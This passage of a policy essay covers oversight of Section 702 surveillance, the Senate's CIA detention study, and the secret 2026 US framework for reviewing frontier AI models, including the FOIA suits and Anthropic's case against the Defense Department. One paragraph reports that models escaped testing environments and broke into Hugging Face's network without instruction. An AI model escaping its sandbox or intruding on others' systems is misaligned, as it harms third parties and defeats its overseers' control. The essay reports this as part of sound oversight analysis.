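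The plaintiffs' lawyers suggested that the government could tell the judge in private whether it was watching them. Alito objected that a terrorist could then sue to learn whether he was a target, because the judge's decision to dismiss the case or let it continue would reveal the answer. That is a real difficulty, but it leaves the government in control of the evidence needed to start a case against it.

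Alito also noted that others could still challenge the surveillance, including criminal defendants, whom the government must notify if it uses such evidence against them. The government's lawyers had given the Court the same assurance. But prosecutors did not begin notifying defendants of Section 702 surveillance until late 2013. One defendant they then notified, Agron Hasbajrami, had already pleaded guilty to a terrorism charge. In January 2025, more than 16 years after Congress enacted Section 702, a trial judge held that the FBI's warrantless searches of his communications had violated the Constitution, the first ruling of its kind, and an appeals court heard arguments in April 2026, according to the ACLU (2026).

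Leaks changed who could sue. After the *Guardian* published the Verizon order, the ACLU could establish standing as a Verizon customer, and it won its 2015 appeal on telephone records. But proof of surveillance is not always enough for a suit to proceed. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged the NSA's searches of internet traffic and lost when a court accepted the state secrets privilege, Reason (2023) reported. After *Fazaga*, plaintiffs could not overcome that privilege by invoking FISA's procedure for judges to read surveillance records.

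### The unpublished ruling of March 2026

Section 702 has since become the largest test of the 2015 reforms. Each year the government submits its rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching data, and the court may approve them for up to 12 months. The government had about 350,000 foreign targets in 2025. It also collects the messages of Americans who communicate with them, and agencies can search for those messages without a warrant.

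On March 17, 2026, the court approved another year of collection but criticized the filters. After retrieving a foreign target's messages, an analyst can use these filters to narrow the results to those involving a particular American. The court reportedly decided that this amounts to a search for the American. According to a WIRED report summarized in VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), the filters let analysts avoid the approvals, written justifications and records that the law requires for such searches. The *New York Times* reported in April that agencies would have to rebuild the tools. The Justice Department is appealing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026).

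The public knows this only from the press and unclassified talking points, because the government has not released the ruling. Congress received it in April, shortly before Section 702 was due to expire. Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, then asked the administration to publish it within 15 days, according to *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. The administration did not. On June 3, Wyden (2026) urged senators and their cleared staff to read a classified letter in which he described the court's findings. The letter let him inform colleagues without breaking the secrecy rules, but voters could not read it.

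Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12. According to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, the law had lost much of its Democratic support because President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, as acting intelligence director. Collection continued because the law keeps existing court approvals in force until they expire on March 17, 2027. An expiry date is one of Congress's best tools for getting information, and this rule weakened it by letting collection continue after a lapse.

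The administration also missed the 180-day legal deadline of September 13 for releasing the ruling, according to Baratta's *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (2026). In July, Todd Blanche, now the attorney general, had answered "Yes" when senators asked in writing whether he would meet it. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by November 6. On November 24 EPIC, a privacy group, sued for the ruling under FOIA. The ruling was still secret in early December, while officials and some members of both parties wanted to renew Section 702 before the new Congress met in January, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

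It is unclear from published statistics how serious the problem is. The FBI counted 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, which suggests that reforms in 2024 and earlier had a large effect. But the Justice Department told the court in February 2025 that another FBI filter had been running searches nobody counted. If other filters did the same, the true number is higher. Mother Jones reported that FBI searches concerning journalists, politicians and religious groups rose more than 200 percent in 2025, to 839.

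Wyden has warned of a secret interpretation of Section 702 that is unrelated to the March ruling. He was right about telephone records, so his warning deserves some weight, but outsiders cannot judge it.

### The Senate's study of CIA detention

The Senate intelligence committee learned far more about the CIA's secret prisons than it had about the NSA's surveillance, but only after the prison program had ended. In December 2007 the *Times* reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Committee staff read the cables describing what the tapes had shown, and in March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to examine the whole program.

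The staff worked for years in a building the CIA had leased in Virginia, searching more than six million pages of agency records. Their study ran to about 6,700 pages, with some 38,000 footnotes. They identified at least 119 prisoners, 26 of whom the CIA had held wrongly by its own standards. They also compared each of the CIA's main examples of success from harsh interrogation with the agency's own cables, which often showed that the information had come from somewhere else. They concluded that harsh interrogation had not been an effective way to obtain intelligence, and that the agency had repeatedly given the White House, the Justice Department and Congress inaccurate information about it.

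The CIA accepted in 2013 that it had managed the program badly, but disputed that the interrogations had produced nothing of unique value. Most of the committee's Republicans objected that the staff had interviewed no CIA officers. The staff had avoided interviews because of a criminal investigation into the same events, and used records of earlier interviews instead. The objection is fair where the study infers what officials intended, but weaker where it compares the agency's claims with its cables.

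The staff also found an internal CIA review, begun under director Leon Panetta, that seemed to support some of their conclusions. The CIA suspected that the staff had obtained it improperly, and its officers searched the part of the computer network reserved for the committee. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, said on the Senate floor in March 2014 that the agency may have violated the Constitution. CIA director John Brennan denied any hacking. In July the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and Brennan apologized. The Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone, and a CIA review board recommended no punishment.

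In December 2014, after months of argument over redactions, the committee published a summary of about 500 pages. The following year, Congress limited government interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual. The full study remains classified, and courts have held that FOIA does not cover it because it belongs to Congress.

### The case for the system

Defenders point out that the disputed surveillance programs had some oversight. More than a dozen judges approved the telephone records program, and Congress renewed the law behind it after the committees had the chance to study the program. Most members who knew the details supported it. They may have been right that the public would accept the program if people could see the same threats. Defenders also say that many violations came to light because officials reported their own errors.

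Section 702 has a stronger claim to usefulness than the telephone records did. HPSCI Minority's *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026), from the House committee's Democrats, credited it with contributing to 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing. Representative Himes's office (2026) cited 56 reforms Congress made in 2024 and said there had been "zero evidence of intentional abuse" since. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argued that the Constitution does not always require a warrant when the government collects or searches foreign intelligence. The court also has a good reason for its secrecy. Communications intelligence is fragile, as the subtitle of FPRI's *Why So Secret?* (2018) stresses, and a target who learns of a method can switch to another telephone or app.

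These arguments support secrecy about targets and techniques much better than secrecy about what the law means. The government published the legal theory behind the telephone program in 2013 without naming a suspect, and Congress then rejected the theory. The claim that Section 702 is closely supervised has also weakened. According to *Wyden Calls for Reforms to FISA Section 702*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, Trump fired the privacy board's three Democratic members, leaving it with one member. The FBI also closed an office that audited its searches.

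### The five questions

The executive branch told a few committee leaders about the warrantless surveillance program in 2001 and the full committees in 2006. For most of that time, the presiding judge was the only member of the surveillance court who knew about it. The CIA briefed the Senate committee's leaders on harsh interrogation in September 2002, after it had waterboarded Abu Zubaydah. The full committee learned of the interrogation program in September 2006, on the day President Bush announced it publicly.

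Overseers received the best formal notice about the telephone records program, since judges approved it in advance and the committees knew of it. Yet Walton, an experienced judge who could question officials under oath, did not know for years how the NSA's software worked. Rockefeller had even less chance of understanding what he was told. The staff who investigated detention did much better because they had time and access to the original records, so they could check briefings against the facts.

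Committee members who objected to a program could write letters, warn the public in vague terms or try to change the law. Senator Ron Wyden did all three but still could not correct a false answer given in front of him. The surveillance court could directly refuse or restrict a program, but in March 2026 it let collection continue while ordering changes. Congress ended bulk telephone collection only after the public learned about it.

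Newspapers and a leaker revealed the warrantless program after four years and the telephone records about twelve years after the NSA began collecting them. The detention summary, which took more than five years of work, was the only major disclosure that a committee forced. The surveillance court's opinions now reach the public more often than before 2015, but the March 2026 ruling shows that the executive can miss the deadline for publishing one without immediate penalty.

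## Congress and the unpublished US rules for reviewing frontier AI models, 2026

Trump administration officials finished their rules for reviewing frontier AI models in the summer of 2026 and showed them to selected companies, but did not release them to the public. Some parts of the review process are classified, but the rules themselves are not. Congress had set no deadline for releasing them. It had set one for the surveillance court's ruling of March 2026, but the administration missed it.

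### What Executive Order 14409 provides

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a way of reviewing AI models before release.

The three agencies had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for scoring AI models on tasks that test "advanced cyber capabilities," such as the ability to find or exploit software flaws on a large scale, as Tech Policy Press explains. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached it, after consulting CISA and the president's cyber and science advisers. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that could automate AI research would not qualify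 unless it was also good at hacking.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. It lets a developer ask the government whether a model in development will qualify. The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Under the order, the 30 days come before this limited release, although press reports usually describe them as coming before the later public release.

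The order's section on frontier models states that it does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The order also gives no one a right to enforce it in court, so a company could not use it to challenge the NSA director's decision.

The order does not require officials to report to Congress. They need not send any committee the benchmark, the threshold, a list of designated models or the results of a review. New military special access programs, by contrast, require advance notice to Congress.

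In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined and relied on money Congress had already appropriated. A request for new money would have given members an early chance to ask questions, as one did with the atomic bomb project in 1945.

### Reviews before the rules were ready

The government was already intervening in the release of AI models while it wrote the framework. On June 9 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the government's main AI testing unit, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies, according to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing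 Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials behind the instruction. Others in the administration thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

Despite the halt, NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 17. Six days later, it released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, on another Chinese model. It remained unclear whether CAISI could still publish findings from its pre-release tests of American models.

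On June 12 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The directive covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States," according to a company statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department used its power over exports, which can cover sharing technology with a foreigner in the United States.

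Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. The details come from a letter five Democratic senators sent to the administration on August 3 (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The department did not at first disclose its security concern, which was later described as a narrow "jailbreak," a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Officials and the company then negotiated in private. The department let a defined group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls entirely on June 30.

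The order's promise about licensing covers only its own section on frontier models, so the directive did not contradict it. But the directive showed developers that the government could use a different law to take a product off the market in an afternoon, without giving a reason. A company deciding whether to join a voluntary review would probably keep that in mind. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the episode might affect companies' compliance.

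OpenAI limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, on the day that Anthropic's partners regained access to Mythos 5. The senators wrote that OpenAI did so after discussions with the administration, but it is unclear whether officials demanded the limit or the company offered it. The model was fully released on July 9, after the government had worked closely with OpenAI, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The government had therefore influenced releases by two leading American developers before finishing its rules for doing so.

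Events in July gave officials a good reason to want early access. During an internal test, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to. Anthropic later confirmed three similar break-ins by its own models.

### The framework of August 2026

On August 3 a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline" of August 1. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The next day White House staff went over the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini's sources also mentioned a variety of smaller companies, but a source told Fortune (2026) that only a handful of companies were in the room.

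The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to three people cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on October 6. Officials did not let anyone at the August meeting scan or photograph the final text, so the invited companies had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

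People briefed on the framework told Axios that it defined a covered frontier model as a closed model (one whose developer keeps control of it) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). It did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." Another source later paraphrased the definition as the government telling companies, "you know what I mean." The classified threshold may make the definition precise for the NSA, but companies that cannot see it have to ask whether a model is covered.

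The framework excluded open models, which anyone can download and run. That is a large gap for a policy about hacking, although a government review before release would do little about Chinese companies that never submit their models. A day later, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the administration was considering expanding the framework to open models.

During the 30 days, the government would store a model in a high-security environment, restrict which employees could use it, and keep detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. This makes the test more realistic, but officials would first examine a model at the end of its development, possibly after the company had used earlier versions internally for months, including for AI research.

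The final text did not set up a process for companies to publicly report incidents that advanced models cause before release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Companies might still have to tell the government privately, but the public would depend on the company or the victim to disclose what happened.

### Classified by the order, or merely withheld

The order classifies the benchmarking process and therefore the threshold. Officials can share their assessments with developers and researchers when they think it appropriate. If the tests used secret information about software flaws or foreign hackers, officials would also need to protect it.

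The order does not classify the framework. The White House official who announced its completion seemed to concede this, saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." CAISI's assessments were not inherently secret either. The unit's NIST page, now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still assigns it to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security.

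Officials must find that disclosure would do damage before they classify a document, but they can decline to publish one without such a finding. The clearance rules do not apply to the framework, so a senator who obtained a copy could discuss it with any aide or outside expert, unless the senator had agreed to keep it confidential.

FOIA's exemption for classified records would not cover an unclassified framework, but other exemptions might protect trade secrets or parts of the government's internal discussions. Courts would have to decide whether they do. A critic quoted by Mitchell argued that the agencies involved could not claim executive privilege and that final decisions of this kind were "textbook public records." That seems right as a general principle, but an administration could argue that a voluntary arrangement it is still adjusting with companies is not a final decision.

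### The case for secrecy and the case against it

The administration has said little publicly to defend keeping the framework secret. The White House did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons in August. A month later an official told Axios only that the White House was still working with industry to carry out the framework.

There are good arguments for keeping the benchmark secret, though officials have not made them at length. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do well or badly on them, which would make the score useless. A hostile government could learn from the tasks which kinds of attack the NSA worries about most. Some secrecy about the framework is also reasonable, because knowing where the government stores a valuable model would help anyone trying to steal it. And companies may be franker with officials if they expect the exchange to stay private.

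These arguments do not justify keeping secret who conducts a review, how long it takes, what happens if a model does badly, or how a company can contest the result. Twenty-eight groups made roughly this point in a letter to Trump on September 9, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group. The signers ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left. They accepted that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but argued that the government had to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that showing the rules only to the largest companies could entrench those companies at the expense of smaller ones.

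Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy institute, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The secrecy is harder to defend because the rules are voluntary, and a company that was not briefed may stay out of a process it knows nothing about. Theresa Payton, a former chief information officer in the George W. Bush White House, told Mitchell that nobody had a good understanding of what would get a model into trouble.

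The five Democratic senators wrote that if customers cannot predict when Washington will cut off an American model, some will choose a Chinese one. After the June directive, the stock price of a Chinese AI company under American trade restrictions roughly doubled. The rise may have had other causes as well, but losing both Anthropic models for nearly three weeks harmed their users.

Critics also disagree about what the secret rules do. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market group, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than anything under President Biden. Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal think the arrangement is too weak. Outsiders cannot tell which view is more accurate without reading the framework.

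### What Congress knew

Some members and aides knew a lot about the models themselves. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to the staff of a House committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff. The briefings covered what new models could do and what that meant for critical infrastructure security. They were useful, but the companies volunteered them and chose what to include.

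Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, had seen a draft of Executive Order 14409 before Trump signed it. At a hearing on June 3 he told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the final order was a "watered-down" version, FedScoop reported. Bessent replied that the only change was a shorter deadline, 30 days instead of 90, for setting up a clearinghouse for information on software flaws. Warner insisted that the draft he had seen was "stronger than strictly voluntary."

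Warren and Blumenthal later expanded on Warner's complaint in a letter described in Li Dan's Chinese-language report for the financial news site Wallstreetcn. According to the senators, a May draft from the national cyber director's office would have required a 60-day government evaluation, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited group of users, and would have let the government block a model whose risks it found unacceptable. Citing press reports, they wrote that officials made the process voluntary after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. They said the testing window then shrank from 90 days to 30 after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI reportedly took concerns to Trump.

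Bessent and the senators may have been comparing the final order with different drafts. Gizmodo also mentioned reports of an earlier 90-day review, which supports the senators on that point. The drafts would settle the matter. Warren and Blumenthal asked for them by October 19, along with records of meetings with companies and the replies to a 31-question survey that the cyber director's office had reportedly sent to industry. They also asked what the tests measured and what the government would do if a model failed.

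That letter was one of several from Congress. On June 8 Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked its Republican chairman to hold a hearing with Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She could not call one herself because she was in the minority.

Republicans also wrote to the administration. In a June 26 letter, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina urged the White House to let CAISI keep working and to publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role, but argued that published findings helped other researchers and had warned American businesses about flaws in Chinese models. This last argument may have had some influence, since the two assessments CAISI released in July were of Chinese models. In September, Senator Todd Young of Indiana asked Secretary of State Marco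 Rubio for formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*).

The August 3 letter from Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly was the most detailed. It asked nine questions, including:

- which standards and legal powers the administration would use to restrict a model;
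- whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking;
- how a company could respond to a finding or appeal it;
- how officials recorded changes they had asked a company to make to a model, particularly when they had raised the prospect of a penalty.

The senators requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They also reminded the administration that Congress had delegated its power over exports and so had to be kept "fully apprised" of how officials used it. This wording is close to the "fully and currently informed" standard, but the letter does not create a legal duty.

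It is unclear whether any committee has received the framework or a closed briefing on it. Warner would be among the first to hear of a secret briefing on the NSA's work, and on August 4 *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) described the standards as opaque, but the framework was then only days old. The groups that wrote to Trump in September thought lawmakers still needed "full access" to it, and Warren and Blumenthal were still asking what it contained in October. Those requests suggest that officials had not shared it widely in Congress, but they do not rule out a private briefing for a few leaders, like those for the warrantless surveillance program.

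Committees can handle classified material on AI when they have it. On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models, with a public text of about 50 pages and a classified annex. The public text describes in detail how those models are used and what risks they pose. Officials could publish the framework in the same way, with the benchmark in an annex for cleared readers.

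### Bills, a task force and a new majority

Congress has not given itself a right to information about these reviews. The Congressional Research Service named two relevant proposals in July. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would require developers to have certain models evaluated before deployment, and the law firm Steptoe (2026) still listed it among federal AI bills in early August. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would set rules on transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models. Both concern what developers must do or disclose, and neither, as the service described it, would require the NSA to tell a committee which models it had designated.

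As of September 9, Congress had also passed no law on how companies should report AI incidents, according to Axios. Any bill that has not become law expires when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The administration has moved more of its AI work toward the White House and the intelligence agencies. On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the *Washington Examiner* reported that month. Clayton's role might strengthen the intelligence committees' claim to be kept informed, but whether the law on intelligence reporting covers the benchmark is unsettled. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This raises doubts about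 the unit's independence and could make it harder to oversee, because presidents resist testimony from their own aides more than from a Commerce Department agency.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. Most of the members who pressed for the framework in 2026 were Democrats without the power to schedule a hearing or issue a subpoena. Warren would normally become chair of the Banking Committee and could hold the hearing she requested in June. Because the framework is unclassified, a committee that subpoenaed it would not have to argue about clearances. The White House could still refuse or claim executive privilege, and a lawsuit might not end until the framework was no longer useful.

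A reporting law would be more durable than a subpoena. Congress could require notice to named committees whenever the NSA designates a model or the Commerce Department restricts one, with a deadline and a classified annex. Trump could veto such a bill, and the new majority would need many Republican votes to override him. Democrats might do better to attach the requirement to a defense or spending bill that he wants to sign. Budd's and Young's letters suggest some Republicans might support at least a modest version. Other Republicans are more worried about alarmism than secrecy. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio, for example, complained in an October letter to Anthropic's chief executive about the company's warnings of human extinction, according to Li.

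### The five questions

The executive branch told selected companies about the framework, and the three leading developers read a draft and sent back changes while senators who had asked about the process were still waiting for answers. No earlier case of unpublished government rules gave private companies such an advantage over Congress. By contrast, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told seven congressional leaders in 1944 what the secret Manhattan Project funds were for.

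Congress learned of the order immediately because Trump published it, and Warner had seen a draft. But officials restricted Anthropic's models before finishing the framework, and neither the order nor the framework is known to require them to notify Congress before taking similar action.

Members were much better placed to understand frontier AI than Rayburn and Thomas were to understand fission. They could use many of the models, read outside evaluations, and question developers willing to brief them. They had no comparable way to judge the NSA's threshold, because only someone who has seen the benchmark can tell whether it is set at the right level. If the threshold is too high, dangerous models will escape review, and if it is too low, officials will gain early access to products that pose little risk.

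In 2026 members of Congress mostly wrote letters, which officials could ignore. The majority party could have demanded more through hearings, subpoenas or spending bills. The order uses existing funds and rests on no new statute, so the reviews did not need congressional approval to begin, and a president could end or rewrite them without it.

The public learned the outline of the framework within days, far sooner than it learned about the atomic bomb or the surveillance programs, because people at the meetings talked to reporters. Outsiders cannot check those accounts against the unpublished text. The public also does not know what the threshold is, which models the NSA has designated, or whether any model has done badly enough in a review for officials to ask its developer to hold it back.

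## Courts and national security claims about AI companies, 2026

By the fall of 2026, senators had written letters seeking the government's rules for reviewing frontier AI models but had not obtained them. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, was suing for the rules under the Freedom of Information Act. In a separate dispute, Anthropic asked two courts to overturn the Defense Department's finding that the company was a risk to national security, winning in one and losing in the other. All these suits depended heavily on how closely a judge would examine an official's claim about national security.

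### The request for the framework

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent nearly identical FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the full text of the framework, the names of participating companies, and the legal authority behind it. It also requested similar records on GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had announced in July, and asked the agencies to provide an index justifying anything they withheld (Protect Democracy, *Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026).

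FOIA gives agencies 10 days to decide whether to speed up an urgent request. Only the Office of the National Cyber Director addressed the substance in that time, saying it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The office (2026) reported 144 overdue requests for the quarter that ended in June, although it had received only 13 new ones and processed 110.

Protect Democracy sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) argued that President Trump's order had classified only the benchmark and threshold for designating models, and that a White House official had described the framework as unclassified. The group said it wanted the terms of the process and the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who use a model before the public does, but not the benchmark or the threshold.

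Protect Democracy also asked the judge to order a response by September 30. Judges rarely set such deadlines in FOIA cases, but they have done so when records would soon lose their value. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) cited a 2006 order about the legal basis for President Bush's warrantless surveillance, which Congress was then holding hearings on. The group argued that each new model was reviewed under rules that outsiders could not examine, and that California legislators were voting on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. It added that GOLD EAGLE relied on a 2015 law protecting companies that share information on cyber threats, and that this law was due to expire on September 30.

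The two sides reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request. On October 30 the government nevertheless refused to release anything, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. The website Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) described the government's letter and index, which covered 30 records totaling 60 pages:

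- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Exemptions 1, 3 and 5);
- a draft executive order from May 24, also seven pages long, with discussion of legal authority between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (Exemption 5);
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the partners cleared to use a model before its release (Exemptions 1, 3 and 4).

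The index shows that the messages began on June 25, so officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The government offered the draft order as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, which suggests that the agencies had no separate legal justification on file, or found none. The draft's date suggests it could be the May draft that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal had requested, which they believed contained a mandatory review, but the index does not show whether it is.

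### What a judge can test

The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in another FOIA case that an agency claiming any exemption must justify its refusal to a judge, who decides the question afresh and reads the exemption narrowly.

Exemption 1 covers properly classified records. Officials wrote that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security," a phrase that matches none of the three levels in the president's classification order, though this may only be loose drafting. The official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified is a bigger problem for the government. Officials may classify documents after someone has requested them, but only one at a time and under a senior official's direction. A judge can ask who classified the framework and when, and can read all seven pages in private.

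The government also showed the framework to companies and sent most of the partner lists by email. It is hard to see how the material could have been classified at the time unless the recipients had clearances and used secure systems. However, judges usually accept a detailed and plausible sworn explanation of why disclosure would do harm.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires agencies to withhold. The government relied on the 2015 cybersecurity law, which protects information about cyber threats and defenses that companies share with the government. Protect Democracy had cited that law's expiry date as a reason to hurry. A judge can test the government's claim without national security expertise by comparing the record with the statute's wording. Rules that officials wrote for their own review do not seem to qualify, unless they include technical details that a company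 supplied. The partner lists came partly from companies, but a customer's name is not obviously information about a cyber threat.

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information. The government said it derived the partner lists from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that business information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A judge can check both conditions, but does not weigh the public's interest in knowing who received a powerful model early. The exemption is probably the government's best argument for withholding the lists, except for any partner that has announced its own access.

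Exemption 5 protects internal communications that an agency's opponent in a lawsuit could not normally obtain. The government invoked it for legal advice, deliberation before a decision, and communications involving the president. The claim is strong for the draft order, which officials wrote before Trump signed the final version. It is weaker for the framework, because courts do not treat a finished policy as deliberation and a White House official had called the framework complete. The presidential privilege may be a greater obstacle to disclosure, since it can also cover final documents. But Exemption 5 applies only to communications within and between agencies, and officials had gone over the framework with the companies it was meant for.

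A judge who finds part of a record exempt can order the agency to release the rest. People at the August meetings told reporters so much about the framework that it is hard to believe the government could not safely release any of it, though leaks do not oblige the government to confirm anything. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6.

### Anthropic v. Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began over how the military could use the company's AI model, Claude. Anthropic wanted safeguards against using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and went public when negotiations broke down. In a social media post on February 27, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk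 and forbade defense contractors to do any business with it, even business unrelated to government work.

Under the relevant law, a supply chain risk is the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system the government buys. In March the department sent Anthropic two letters designating it a supply chain risk, each under a different statute. One was issued under Section 3252, a defense procurement law, and Anthropic challenged it before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. The other was issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and Anthropic challenged it in the D.C. Circuit, which hears such cases directly.

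In March, Lin suspended the measures before her, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) explains that she gave three grounds, each sufficient by itself. The government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, which violated the First Amendment. It had in effect permanently barred the company from federal work without prior notice or a hearing. Hegseth had also exceeded his powers under Section 3252 and acted arbitrarily. Lin rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers argument, and she ruled in favor of agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

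Lin's order canceled the Section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and the orders nine agencies had issued to carry out Trump's instruction. Hegseth's department could still buy its AI from another supplier, as her March order had also made clear (Lin, 2026).

### How the judge looked behind the claim

Lin accepted that the government was "certainly owed deference on weighty issues of national security," as quoted in MLex's *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules* (2026). She then checked the government's reasons against its own records. The department's entire justification was a four-page memorandum that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote after the government had taken two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. In it, Michael assumed that Anthropic kept a back door into its models after deploying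 them, a premise the government later abandoned. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. According to Lee and colleagues, the only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that the department no longer trusted it.

Other evidence pointed to a different motive. The government had to produce emails between Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Lin said in July that the record had "gotten worse for the government," according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Officials were also discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model in sensitive settings, which Lin thought inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. The department had also skipped required steps. The official responsible for assessing the risk had not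 done so, and nobody had given a reasoned explanation of why milder measures would fail.

Lin seems to have decided the case on public evidence. The emails were in the court's open files, Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions online, and published accounts of the ruling mention no classified evidence. The government does not appear to have claimed the state secrets privilege, which could have kept evidence out of the case under the *Reynolds* test. Lin therefore did not have to decide what to do if the department insisted its real reasons were secret.

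### The other designation

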